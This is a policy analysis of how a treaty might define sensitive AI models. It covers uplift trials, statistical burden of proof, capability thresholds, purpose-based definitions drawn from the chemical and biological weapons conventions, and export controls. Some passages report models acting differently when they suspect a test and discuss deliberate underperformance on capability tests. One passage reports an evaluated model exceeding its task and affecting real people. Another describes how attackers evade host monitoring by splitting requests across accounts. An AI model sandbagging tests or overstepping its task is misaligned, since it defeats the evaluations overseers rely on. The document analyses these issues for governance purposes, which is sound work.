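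Trials with people come closest to measuring uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's success over the tools that person already has. Researchers typically divide novices at random into two groups, give one group the model and the other only the comparison tools, and count how many in each complete the task. CSIS describes two such trials in biology. In one, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, and researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multi-stage task.

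The 4.7 figure compares odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), not success rates. The gain it implies therefore depends on how many people succeed without the model. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the same ratio would imply 54% with the model, a gain of 34 points. If only 2% had succeeded, it would imply about 9%, a gain of 7 points. A treaty should therefore set its threshold in percentage points and state the success rate without the model, or a delegation could pick whichever figure suited it.

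The laboratory trial is the more relevant of the two for weapons, because someone who can write a protocol may still be unable to produce a virus. But it used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the latest ones, so it can't rule out a risk from today's models. Trials with people take months to organise and run, and a developer may have released a newer model by the time the results appear.

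Experts can already do much more with AI than novices. In August 2026, according to CSIS, researchers used models trained on genomes to design thousands of candidate bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The team needed specialised models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, so a drafter can infer little about novices from this. The result is a reason to write a separate test for trained biologists, with different tasks and a different comparison group.

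### When the result is uncertain

Suppose a trial gives 50 novices the internet and another 50 the internet plus a model. Five succeed without the model and 12 succeed with it, or 10% and 24%, so the measured uplift is 14 points. With so few people, chance could account for a good deal of that. The usual formula for the uncertainty gives

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90/50 + 0.24 × 0.76/50) = 0.145,

or 14.5 points either way. The 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.5 to 28.5 points. The results are compatible with a model that gives no help and with one that nearly quadruples a novice's chances.

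If the treaty makes a model sensitive at an uplift of 10 points, the label depends on who has to prove what.

| Rule | Figure that decides | Is the model sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive unless the developer shows that uplift is below 10 points | Top of the interval, 28.5 | Yes |
| Sensitive if the best estimate is at least 10 points | Best estimate, 14 | Yes |
| Sensitive only if a government shows that uplift is at least 10 points | Bottom of the interval, −0.5 | No |

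A bigger trial would narrow the interval, but perhaps not enough. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, it would run from about 7 to 21 points, which would show that the model helps but not that it helps by at least 10 points. A government that had to prove a gain of at least 10 points would need about 650 people in each group, more than eight times as many in total as took part in the laboratory trial.

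A small trial can't show that a harmless model is safe either. If 10% succeeded in both groups of 50, the top of the interval would still be nearly 12 points, and a developer with the burden of proof would fail. With about 70 people in each group, the developer would just pass. Requiring the developer to prove safety therefore gives it a reason to pay for large trials, whereas it benefits from small, noisy ones if the government has to prove danger.

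Companies have already had to decide how to treat a model when tests are inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security measures because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons, though it had not established that it had. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July with its ChatGPT agent. Both firms accepted the burden of proof, but they could do so while keeping their products on the market. Governments are likely to accept the same burden for notification or further tests. For a ban, they will probably want proof that the model is dangerous, because otherwise an inconclusive test could keep a harmless product off the market.

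The choice of comparison tools can change the result as much as the burden of proof does. CSIS recommends measuring a model's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of tools the actor already has. If those tools include the latest open-weight models, a new model may add very little risk even though it is dangerous. Suppose each of five successive models improves a novice's chances by 3 points over the one before. None reaches a 10-point threshold, but together they add 15 points. Comparing every model with the tools of a fixed year avoids this problem, but eventually makes almost every model sensitive, including those that add nothing to what people can download for free. Governments could use both baselines, comparing models with the tools of a fixed year to decide which ones they must tell each other about, and with current tools to decide which ones to restrict.

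### How far American and Chinese thresholds overlap

Leading developers set their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, which are a natural starting point for shared definitions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a "High" level for models that give novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a threshold for models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework with "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale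 persuasion and loss of control.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a security policy centre in Geneva, reports that the same four dangers recur in official documents from many countries, and that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia require developers to test for extreme risks before release. The list covers the right subjects, but it settles less than the commentary suggests. Two countries can both test for "biological uplift" and still label the same model differently if one measures how much it helps science graduates compared with the tools of 2021, and the other measures how much it helps schoolchildren compared with today's tools.

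The overlap is strongest for biology and hacking, where the American and Chinese documents describe similar dangers and testers can build similar tasks. It is only partial for loss of control. OpenAI measures whether a model can speed up AI research, while the Chinese framework also covers deception and models copying themselves. Companies disagree about persuasion more than the countries do. OpenAI dropped it from the dangers it tracks in 2025, but Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework later that year. Persuasion is also hard to test, because the effect of propaganda depends on having an audience. CSIS points out that a model can write propaganda at scale without supplying the platform needed to influence anyone.

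None of these documents sets test scores that a treaty could use. Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" leave as much room for argument as those in the 2023 order, and each company can change its thresholds on its own. The Chinese framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, whose models matter more than Shanghai AI Laboratory's. Delegations could still make progress by exchanging descriptions of a few biology and hacking tasks and asking experts on both sides what scores would worry them. If the experts chose very different scores, the delegations would learn that before arguing over specific products.

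The GCSP commentary also supports a proposal by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, to combine a threshold of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations with capabilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". Anthropic's disclosure makes the compute threshold doubtful, since some leading models would fall below it. The capability requirement would miss a model that became dangerous through many small improvements, because that model might not be far ahead of the previous one.

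### Why a low score proves less than a high one

Evaluators know that a model can break into a simulated network once it has done so, but a failure may be due to the model or to poor tools, too few attempts or a badly written prompt. AISI has found that a model's score also depends partly on how much computing power evaluators let it use. If a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an evaluator who tries three times has an 86% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one.

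A treaty can set a budget for capability tests. Evaluators would give the model the tools, time and number of attempts that the specified actor would have, then report the score together with those conditions. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success only if each failure uses few resources and success is easy to recognise. This is often true of hacking but much less true of laboratory work, where each failure uses up materials and days of effort. New tools can raise a model's score after the test, so the treaty should clear a low-scoring model only for a limited time.

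Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempt to measure this in its own models. An investigator used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

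These figures come from tests of how models behave, while a capability definition concerns what they can do. A model might deliberately do badly on a capability test to avoid a restriction, though Anthropic's figures don't demonstrate this. Evaluators can check for it by briefly training a copy of the model on the dangerous task. A large jump in performance after very little training suggests that the model already had the ability. This check requires access to the weights or to the developer's training system, which a company may refuse to give a foreign government. Without such access, a low score from a model that may have detected the test is weak evidence that the model is safe.

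Tests also become too easy as models improve. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. In January METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31. Within weeks the new collection was nearly too easy. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a treaty had set its threshold at 24 hours, its parties could have used that estimate to argue either that the model was above the threshold or that it was below.

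By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Governments therefore can't yet count on AI to write new tests when the existing ones become too easy for it.

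Saturation, when the best models all score near 100% on a test, is less of a problem for a treaty than for researchers who want to rank those models. For a treaty, the test only has to show whether each model is above a line, and an easy test can do that if the line corresponds to a real danger. If every new model passes a realistic test of taking over a hospital network, then every new model is sensitive by that definition. Negotiators may find this inconvenient, but it would not be an error in the test. They would need a harder test only if they wanted stricter duties for the most dangerous models.

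### Tests of skills that defenders need

A hacking test can't separate attackers' models from defenders' models, because both need to find flaws. In one defensive example from CSIS, AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. In another, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. A model that scored zero on every hacking test would probably have been little use for either job.

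CSIS concludes that governments should make sure defenders can use models with hacking skills before attackers do, and should not restrict these models too heavily. This is a good argument against banning every model that passes a hacking test, but a weaker one against testing, because officials need to know which models have the skill before they can give defenders early access. The duties that follow from a test should also depend on the task. Few people have a legitimate need for help producing a nerve agent, so a high score on that task supports a much stricter duty than a high score on finding software flaws.

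Publishing a test is risky because a good set of questions about making a pathogen, with correct answers, is partly a manual for making one. Developers can also train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score without making it more dangerous. CSIS suggests that developers disclose enough about their methods for auditors to check them, but not instructions that would enable misuse. A treaty's public text could specify the harm, the actor, the comparison tools and the score, while evaluators kept the questions secret and replaced them regularly. Rival governments would then have to either trust questions they couldn't read, as they would with the classified benchmark that the United States already uses, or agree to test models together.

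Running a realistic test can be dangerous too. In nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. By October it could resume most of its work. Stricter isolation makes accidents less likely but also removes tools that an attacker would use, so the scores may be too low. If an agreement required every party to run such tests, accidents could also happen in many more places, including countries with much less experience than Britain.

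### Listing traits without a test

Some lawmakers have tried to avoid tests by listing traits that no AI system may have. A broad example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) explains that the bill would ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had set rules. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was broader because it included systems that "match" people across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

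The bill's list of "precursor" traits would cover far more than superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the six it lists. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors wrote in their press release that today's models can do both. Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing products, and that its criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

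The objection is persuasive because the list contains almost none of the five elements of a testable definition. It doesn't specify how often a model must succeed at hacking, against what defences or compared with which tools, so a model that broke into one badly protected computer in a thousand attempts would arguably have the trait. The list also fits poorly with the sponsors' summary, which would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company could hardly remove them if possessing the model were a crime. Still, Reason is a libertarian magazine that dislikes the whole bill, and a press release is weaker evidence than a test result. The sponsors may also want to stop some existing systems, since Sanders compared the bill to hitting the brakes before a cliff.

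"Greatly accelerate" has a similar problem. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because AI helped with the research, and notes that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly". A drafter could replace the phrase with a test, such as whether ten researchers finish a fixed set of projects at least three times as fast with the model as with the tools of January 2026. Experts would argue about the threshold, but companies would know before a release what to measure.

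According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, so the same traits could end up in a draft treaty. They might be tolerable as triggers for a warning between governments, because a vague trait would cause little more than some unnecessary messages. But if they triggered a ban on possession, hospitals and security firms that had downloaded a Chinese open-weight model to repair their own software would be violating the ban.

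## Defining sensitivity by use and user

A hospital might download an open-weight model to repair its own software, and a gang might download the same model to break into hospitals' computer systems. A capability test would score both copies the same. A purpose-based definition distinguishes them by what each holder intends to do, and two disarmament treaties have treated dual-use materials this way for decades.

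### How the chemical and biological treaties define a weapon

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder has it for "purposes not prohibited under this Convention", in "types and quantities" that fit those purposes. The article permits four groups of purposes: peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military purposes that don't involve poisoning people; and law enforcement.

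Chlorine at a waterworks is therefore legal, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if somebody means to gas people with it. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that this approach also covers chemicals that nobody has developed yet. The Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 was not on any of the treaty's lists at the time, but it was still a chemical weapon because of their purpose.

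The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar rule. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) quotes Article I on its page *Biological Weapons Convention*. In that article, governments promise never to hold germs or toxins of a kind or in an amount that has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Both treaties apply no matter how someone made the substance. If a government used an AI model to design a virus for an attack, the virus would already be illegal, without any definition of AI.

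Both treaties treat hardware differently, banning equipment designed to deliver the poison or germs. A shell built to release nerve gas is therefore illegal whatever its owner says it is for.

### What it takes to check a purpose

Inspectors can't see intentions, so the Chemical Weapons Convention gives them things to count. Its three schedules list chemicals that need checking, and a fourth category covers other chemical plants. OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) lists a chemical's history as a weapon among the criteria for Schedule 1. *Thresholds*, published by NACWC, India's authority for the treaty, gives the thresholds for the lower categories.

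| Category | Example | When inspectors can visit |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both mustard gas and some inks | Above 10 kg to 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas that now goes into plastics | Above 200 tonnes a year |
| Other chemical plants | A factory making organic chemicals for medicines | Above 200 tonnes a year |

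Companies have to declare their activities at levels generally a tenth of those that allow an inspection. Governments pass the declarations on every year, and inspectors visit some of the sites to check the declarations against the plant. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 66 governments that had declared relevant activities for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026, including the United States, China and Russia. For 2024, 69 met the deadline and another 21 reported late.

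Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but it counts as a chemical weapon when it is meant to poison people. The definition of a weapon covers far more than inspectors routinely check. A general-purpose model is more like chlorine than sarin, because almost everyone who has one uses it harmlessly.

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties, according to UNODA, but no inspectors. A government that suspects cheating can consult the suspect or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. Negotiators worked for six and a half years on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits, until the United States rejected it in July 2001.

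The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave the reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the materials are toxic and corrosive. An undeclared plant of this kind would be suspicious in itself. In biology, almost any facility of reasonable size could be used for weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of such facilities, and the number kept changing. Visits could also expose trade secrets and work on biological defence.

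Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, answered most of this shortly before the formal rejection. The protocol was meant to raise suspicions that intelligence agencies could follow up, never to prove that a country was cheating. Rosenberg cites Douglas MacEachin, a former CIA official, who thought a cheat would ideally hide a weapons programme inside a commercial plant. Declarations and visits would push the work into secret sites, which are riskier and more complicated to run. Rosenberg also blames Washington for demanding loopholes and then complaining that the text was weak. But Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, argues that the talks would have deadlocked anyway, because some states had always wanted to weaken the convention.

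Governments are still negotiating how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). By late August 2026, a working group had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of a draft report on the subject, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The delegations had not settled whether any verification arrangements could be legally binding. Their final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December, and success there would lead to more talks on verification rather than to inspections.

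Training a leading AI model takes a large, recognisable facility, much as chemical production does, but using one takes only a computer or an internet connection, which are far more common than biology laboratories. A purpose-based definition is about use, so applying it requires evidence of how models are used, which is harder to inspect than training.

### The same words applied to AI

The chemical treaty's definition, adapted as closely as possible, would read:

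> "AI weapons" means AI models and their tools, except when they are intended for purposes this agreement does not prohibit and their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes.

**"AI models and their tools."** This covers every model, just as the chemical treaty starts from every toxic chemical. Including tools accounts for models that become dangerous only when somebody connects them to other software. But a weak chatbot would count as an "AI weapon" if a teenager planned a petty fraud with it. Drafters could exclude such cases by requiring that the model be capable of serious harm, but they would then need capability tests again. Limiting the definition to grave purposes is simpler.

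The Chemical Weapons Convention can outlaw every use of toxic chemicals except a list of "purposes not prohibited" because nearly every government has accepted that poison has no place in war. Governments have reached no such agreement about AI, which many of them use to spy, plan operations and choose targets. Copying the convention's list into an AI agreement would also create loopholes. "Law enforcement" could include police tracking dissidents, and a government might describe breaking into a rival's network as "protective" because it wanted early warning of an attack. A short list of forbidden purposes, such as making biological weapons or shutting down hospitals, would be easier to negotiate, but a harmful purpose nobody thought of would be legal until the parties added it.

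Intended use is harder to identify for a hosted model than for a drum of chemicals, which usually has one owner. A hosted model has a developer, a host and perhaps millions of users at once, some of them attacking the networks that others are defending.

| Whose intention counts | What happens | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's | A model has the same status everywhere | A company that only wants to sell a coding assistant makes every copy legal, including a criminal's |
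| The host's | The company running the model is responsible for it | Most hosts intend only to sell access, and anyone with the weights can be their own host |
| The user's | Each use has its own status | The same model is a weapon in one conversation and a homework helper in the next |

The user's intention is the best basis for defining sensitivity, because the user decides whether to attack anybody. The agreement would then restrict uses instead of listing sensitive models. Developers and hosts would need a separate duty based on what they know, such as a ban on supplying anyone they have good reason to believe has a forbidden purpose.

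In chemistry, the phrase **"types and quantities"** lets inspectors infer a purpose from physical evidence. A laboratory that tests gas masks has a use for a few grams of sarin, but not for 50 tonnes. The number of copies of an AI model reveals almost nothing about purpose, because one copy can become a thousand within hours. The amount of work the model does is a better equivalent. Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to check each of its 300 servers once a month, at two hours per server. That is 600 hours of work a month, which one agent running continuously could finish. If the hospital's account is running 1,000 agents day and night, somebody should ask why, because that is about 1,200 times what the stated purpose requires.

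This would help catch large operations like the attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents. It would be much less useful against a single careful intruder, since Anthropic's engineers needed only one night to get a working exploit from Mythos Preview. A large software company could also justify almost any quantity. "Types" has a similar weakness, because a model with its refusals removed and extra training on attack methods would look odd in a school but normal at a firm that tests its clients' defences.

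Of the rules in the old treaties, the one on hardware is the easiest to apply to AI. A package that combines a model with software for spreading ransomware and collecting payments is designed for crime, and a court could establish that by examining the package. This fits Hickey's finding that the purpose of AI becomes clearer once somebody has built it into a larger system. However, the rule would not cover an attacker who uses an ordinary coding assistant.

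### Military use

Some agreements use a cruder test of purpose, based on whether the user is a military force. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not binding. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It defines AI loosely, as the ability of machines to do things that would otherwise take human intelligence. That definition would be too loose for a ban, but it does little harm here because the declaration only calls for sensible precautions by armed forces, such as testing their systems, training their staff and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A navy that uses AI to schedule engine repairs can easily meet those requirements.

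The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar documents, but support from the countries that matter most has shrunk. The United States and China both backed the first document, in The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. Both countries declined in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed.

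Talks on autonomous weapons concern a narrower and more dangerous use. Delegates have worked with a description of a weapon system that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. A general-purpose model falls under this description only when somebody builds it into such a weapon, so nobody has to classify the model itself. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, and in November 2026 they again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American as well as Russian opposition. The compromise left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, according to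 CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Having a fairly usable definition was not enough to persuade governments that wanted to avoid committing themselves.

A definition limited to armed forces also leaves out civilian intelligence agencies, which could run the same model on the same targets as an army.

### Listed users and export law

Export law offers a more flexible way to define sensitivity by user. Under American rules, a product that normally needs no licence can require one if the seller knows that the buyer will use it for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. "Knowing" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the rule by deliberately not asking. Similar rules apply to sales to military and intelligence bodies in certain countries, and the US government acted against two Anthropic models in June 2026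 on the grounds of military-intelligence use. The European Union has a comparable rule for products that are not on its control list. The US government also publishes lists of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods.

Rules based on use and user have an advantage for general-purpose models because regulators don't have to decide whether the technology itself is sensitive. The same pump can need a licence when sold to a missile factory but not when sold to a dairy. But these rules work best when a company sells a few expensive machines to customers it can visit. An AI provider may have millions of customers, and a listed laboratory can open an account through an unlisted trading company. When a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no buyer to check.

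Rivals would also struggle to agree on a list of users. Washington would want to list the Chinese army and Beijing the American one, and neither would sign a text that restricted its own forces but not the other's. They could more easily agree on non-state groups, the users that Bessent wanted in May to keep away from advanced models. They could start from UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, which requires every country to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors, defined as people or organisations not acting under a state's lawful authority. This definition covers groups that nobody has heard of yet. It would be harder to apply to hackers whom a government tolerates or quietly pays, because the government would deny any connection and the victim would probably not believe it.

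### Surveillance and targeting

Most lists of forbidden purposes begin with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that this focus on hypothetical dangers has distracted policymakers from how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, and finding and selecting targets. They point to Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli army has used in Gaza and that depend on personal data. They acknowledge that none of the three is a general-purpose model, but they also cite commercial plans to use such models for the same kind of work, including a contractor's product that writes targeting reports from public sources.

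Khlaaf and colleagues attribute the danger to the enormous amounts of personal data that developers use to train commercial models. This data can help an advertiser or an army find someone. A 2024 American order restricted sales of sensitive personal data to hostile countries but did not cover models trained on the same data. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training and keeping military AI separate from commercial models.

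A treaty that defined sensitive AI by its usefulness for weapons of mass destruction would indeed miss a model that picks out people for an air strike, even if the model made many mistakes. Leaving personal data out of training is a less convincing remedy, because it makes little difference when an intelligence agency can feed intercepted phone records into any capable model. Treating limits on publishing weights as futile also goes too far. People can extract some training data from a hosted model or train another model to imitate it, but this takes effort and the host may notice, whereas downloading the weights gives them the whole model at once.

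A drafter who accepts the objection can add "selecting people for attack" to the uses an agreement covers. The governments that do this are unlikely to ban it, so a milder duty, such as requiring a person to check the evidence for each target, is more likely to be agreed. Surveillance is harder to include, because every government does it and most call it law enforcement. A ban on "AI surveillance" would cover a camera that reads number plates at a car park, but an exemption for lawful surveillance would let each government decide what to exempt.

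### What a host can see

All these definitions depend on somebody learning how people use a model. A company that hosts one can read the requests, which sometimes leave little doubt about the user's purpose, as when criminals had Claude write ransom notes. But a request to find a flaw in a program and show that it can be exploited could equally come from the program's owner or from a thief. The host can ask for proof that the customer owns the target, but a patient attacker can divide the job into innocent-looking requests and spread them over several accounts.

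Automatic monitoring also produces many false alarms, because so few users are planning attacks. Suppose a provider has 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 are planning attacks. A monitor that flags 90% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 900 attackers and about 10,000 innocent people. That is acceptable if a flag leads to a few questions, but not if it leads straight to a report to a foreign government.

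Companies that host models see less of the uses that governments worry about most. An army can run a model on its own closed network and keep the developer out, and it would be very unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read its requests. When someone runs a model from downloaded weights, only that user sees the requests. If the user rents chips from a cloud company, the company can tell that the chips are in use but may not know what for.

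This weakens MacEachin's argument when it is applied to AI. A biological weapons programme forced out of a commercial plant becomes slower and riskier, whereas a hacker forced off a hosted model downloads one that is four to seven months behind, going by AISI's comparison of Chinese and American models. Investigating afterwards is also harder. Chemists can take samples where chlorine has killed people, but a hacked network may contain no evidence of which model helped, or whether any did.

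### Uses that governments can give up

A government can still renounce a use of AI that it controls itself. The best example is Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It required no inspector to examine a model. Britain, France and the United States had made a broader promise in 2022, to keep people in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" could cover the early-warning models that the 2024 statement leaves out.

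Even this promise was difficult to extend. The first version of the 2023 Political Declaration, published that February, included similar language on nuclear weapons, but the version that governments endorsed in November left it out. Such a promise is also hard to check, since an officer might rely on a model's advice without telling anybody. It therefore depends on each government's willingness to keep it.

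A promise between governments works for nuclear weapons because only nine countries have the weapons and each government tightly controls their use. It wouldn't work the same way for hacking tools because far too many people have them.

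## Writing exemptions and keeping the definition current

Export officials have decades of experience with technology that is too widely owned to ban, such as fast computers and encryption software. They control it through lists, and much of their work is exempting ordinary products and updating the numerical thresholds before they go out of date.

### How a control list works

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a non-binding group of 42 states founded in 1996, maintains the main multilateral list of civilian goods with military uses. A typical entry describes a kind of item and sets a measurable limit, such as speed or precision, above which a seller needs a licence. Notes exempt some products that the entry would otherwise cover. For example, the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* points out that the list leaves out software "generally available to the public". Broadly, this means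 software that shops sell to anyone and buyers can install without much help.

Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which China has not joined, can propose a change to its control lists. Government experts negotiate over the proposal during the year, and members adopt it at their December meeting if they all agree. Each government then has to write the change into its own law. Because Russia is a member and can block any change, the United States, Britain and others have since 2022 adopted matching controls on items such as quantum computers without waiting for consensus.

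AI models do not appear to be on the Wassenaar list as of 2026. The Centre for Future Generations found in about 2024 that no widely accepted multilateral framework explicitly classed advanced AI models as dual-use, though entries on software for developing weapons might cover some of them indirectly. In November 2026 the United States deleted its own entry on model weights, which it probably would not have done if it had just agreed to a Wassenaar one.

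An AI agreement that copied the note on publicly available software would exempt almost every important model, because the leading chatbots are sold to the public. Three older controls are better guides to what to exempt and how often to revise the definition.

### Computers that outgrew the limit

In January 1996 the United States began letting companies export computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) without a licence to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. Ordinary machines soon approached the limits. A 1999 Apple advertisement showed the Power Mac G4 surrounded by tanks and boasted that the government had classified it as a weapon. Officials raised the civilian limit five times between July 1999 and January 2002, when it reached 190,000 MTOPS, 27 times the 1996 figure. Congress had slowed these increases with a 1997 law that made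 the president wait 180 days before raising a related reporting limit, but in 2000 it cut the wait to 60 days.

Raising the limits did not fix the unit, MTOPS, which described the theoretical speed of a computer. A buyer could still link many uncontrolled computers into a powerful cluster. The GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in December 2000 that the control system was ineffective. Wassenaar's members agreed on a new unit, "adjusted peak performance", in December 2005, and the United States adopted it in April 2006, ten years after the 1996 limit. The new limit also had to be raised, from 0.75 weighted teraflops in 2006 to 29 by 2018. Negotiators who set a compute threshold for AI should expect to change the number often and eventually to replace the unit.

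### Encryption for the mass market

Encryption's strength depends partly on the length of its key in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. From 1992 American companies could easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion possible keys, while customers at home could buy 128-bit products. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit message in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. The following year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit message in under three days. By then the export limit mostly kept good security from American companies' foreign customers.

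Wassenaar's members stopped controlling mass-market encryption products with keys of up to 64 bits in December 1998 and dropped that limit two years later. The United States allowed exports of retail encryption of any strength, after a review, in January 2000. Correcting the controls took about eight years, but the weak encryption did damage for much longer because programmers had built "export-grade" options into web software and left them there. In *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015), Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed that an attacker could force connections to use one of these options and estimated that this could compromise connections to 7% of the million most popular secure websites.

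Wassenaar's note on mass-market encryption exempts products only if users can't easily change the cryptography. A similar condition would suit AI. It could exempt a hosted model whose users can't remove its safeguards, but not an open-weight model, since anyone can retrain it. This would be narrower than exempting everything on general sale. Officials would have to test the safeguards, because the exemption would depend on them working.

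### Defenders covered by a rule on hacking tools

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added entries on "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data or make the computer run someone else's instructions. They wanted to stop companies from selling spying tools to repressive governments. The entries controlled the tools for creating and operating intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. A researcher who finds a flaw and writes code to prove it may be developing intrusion software, so sending the details to a colleague or a software company abroad could require a licence.

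The problem became obvious in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed to put the entries into American law. It received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical. That September, legal risk led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers would have demonstrated flaws so that manufacturers could fix them. European governments had been applying the 2013 text since the start of 2015.

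The United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. The original text had described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. In December 2017 the members fixed this by exempting technology exchanged to disclose a security flaw or respond to an attack, and they narrowed the wording on tools. The rewrite took four years, and the American version took effect only in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision. An AI agreement that restricts models with hacking skills will need similar exemptions from the start.

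### The American control on model weights

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the United States created an export control on model weights, listed as 4E091. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The bureau would normally refuse the licence, because one stolen copy could spread everywhere. Companies based in the United States or 18 friendly countries and territories could receive the weights without a licence if they met security standards and did not store them in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

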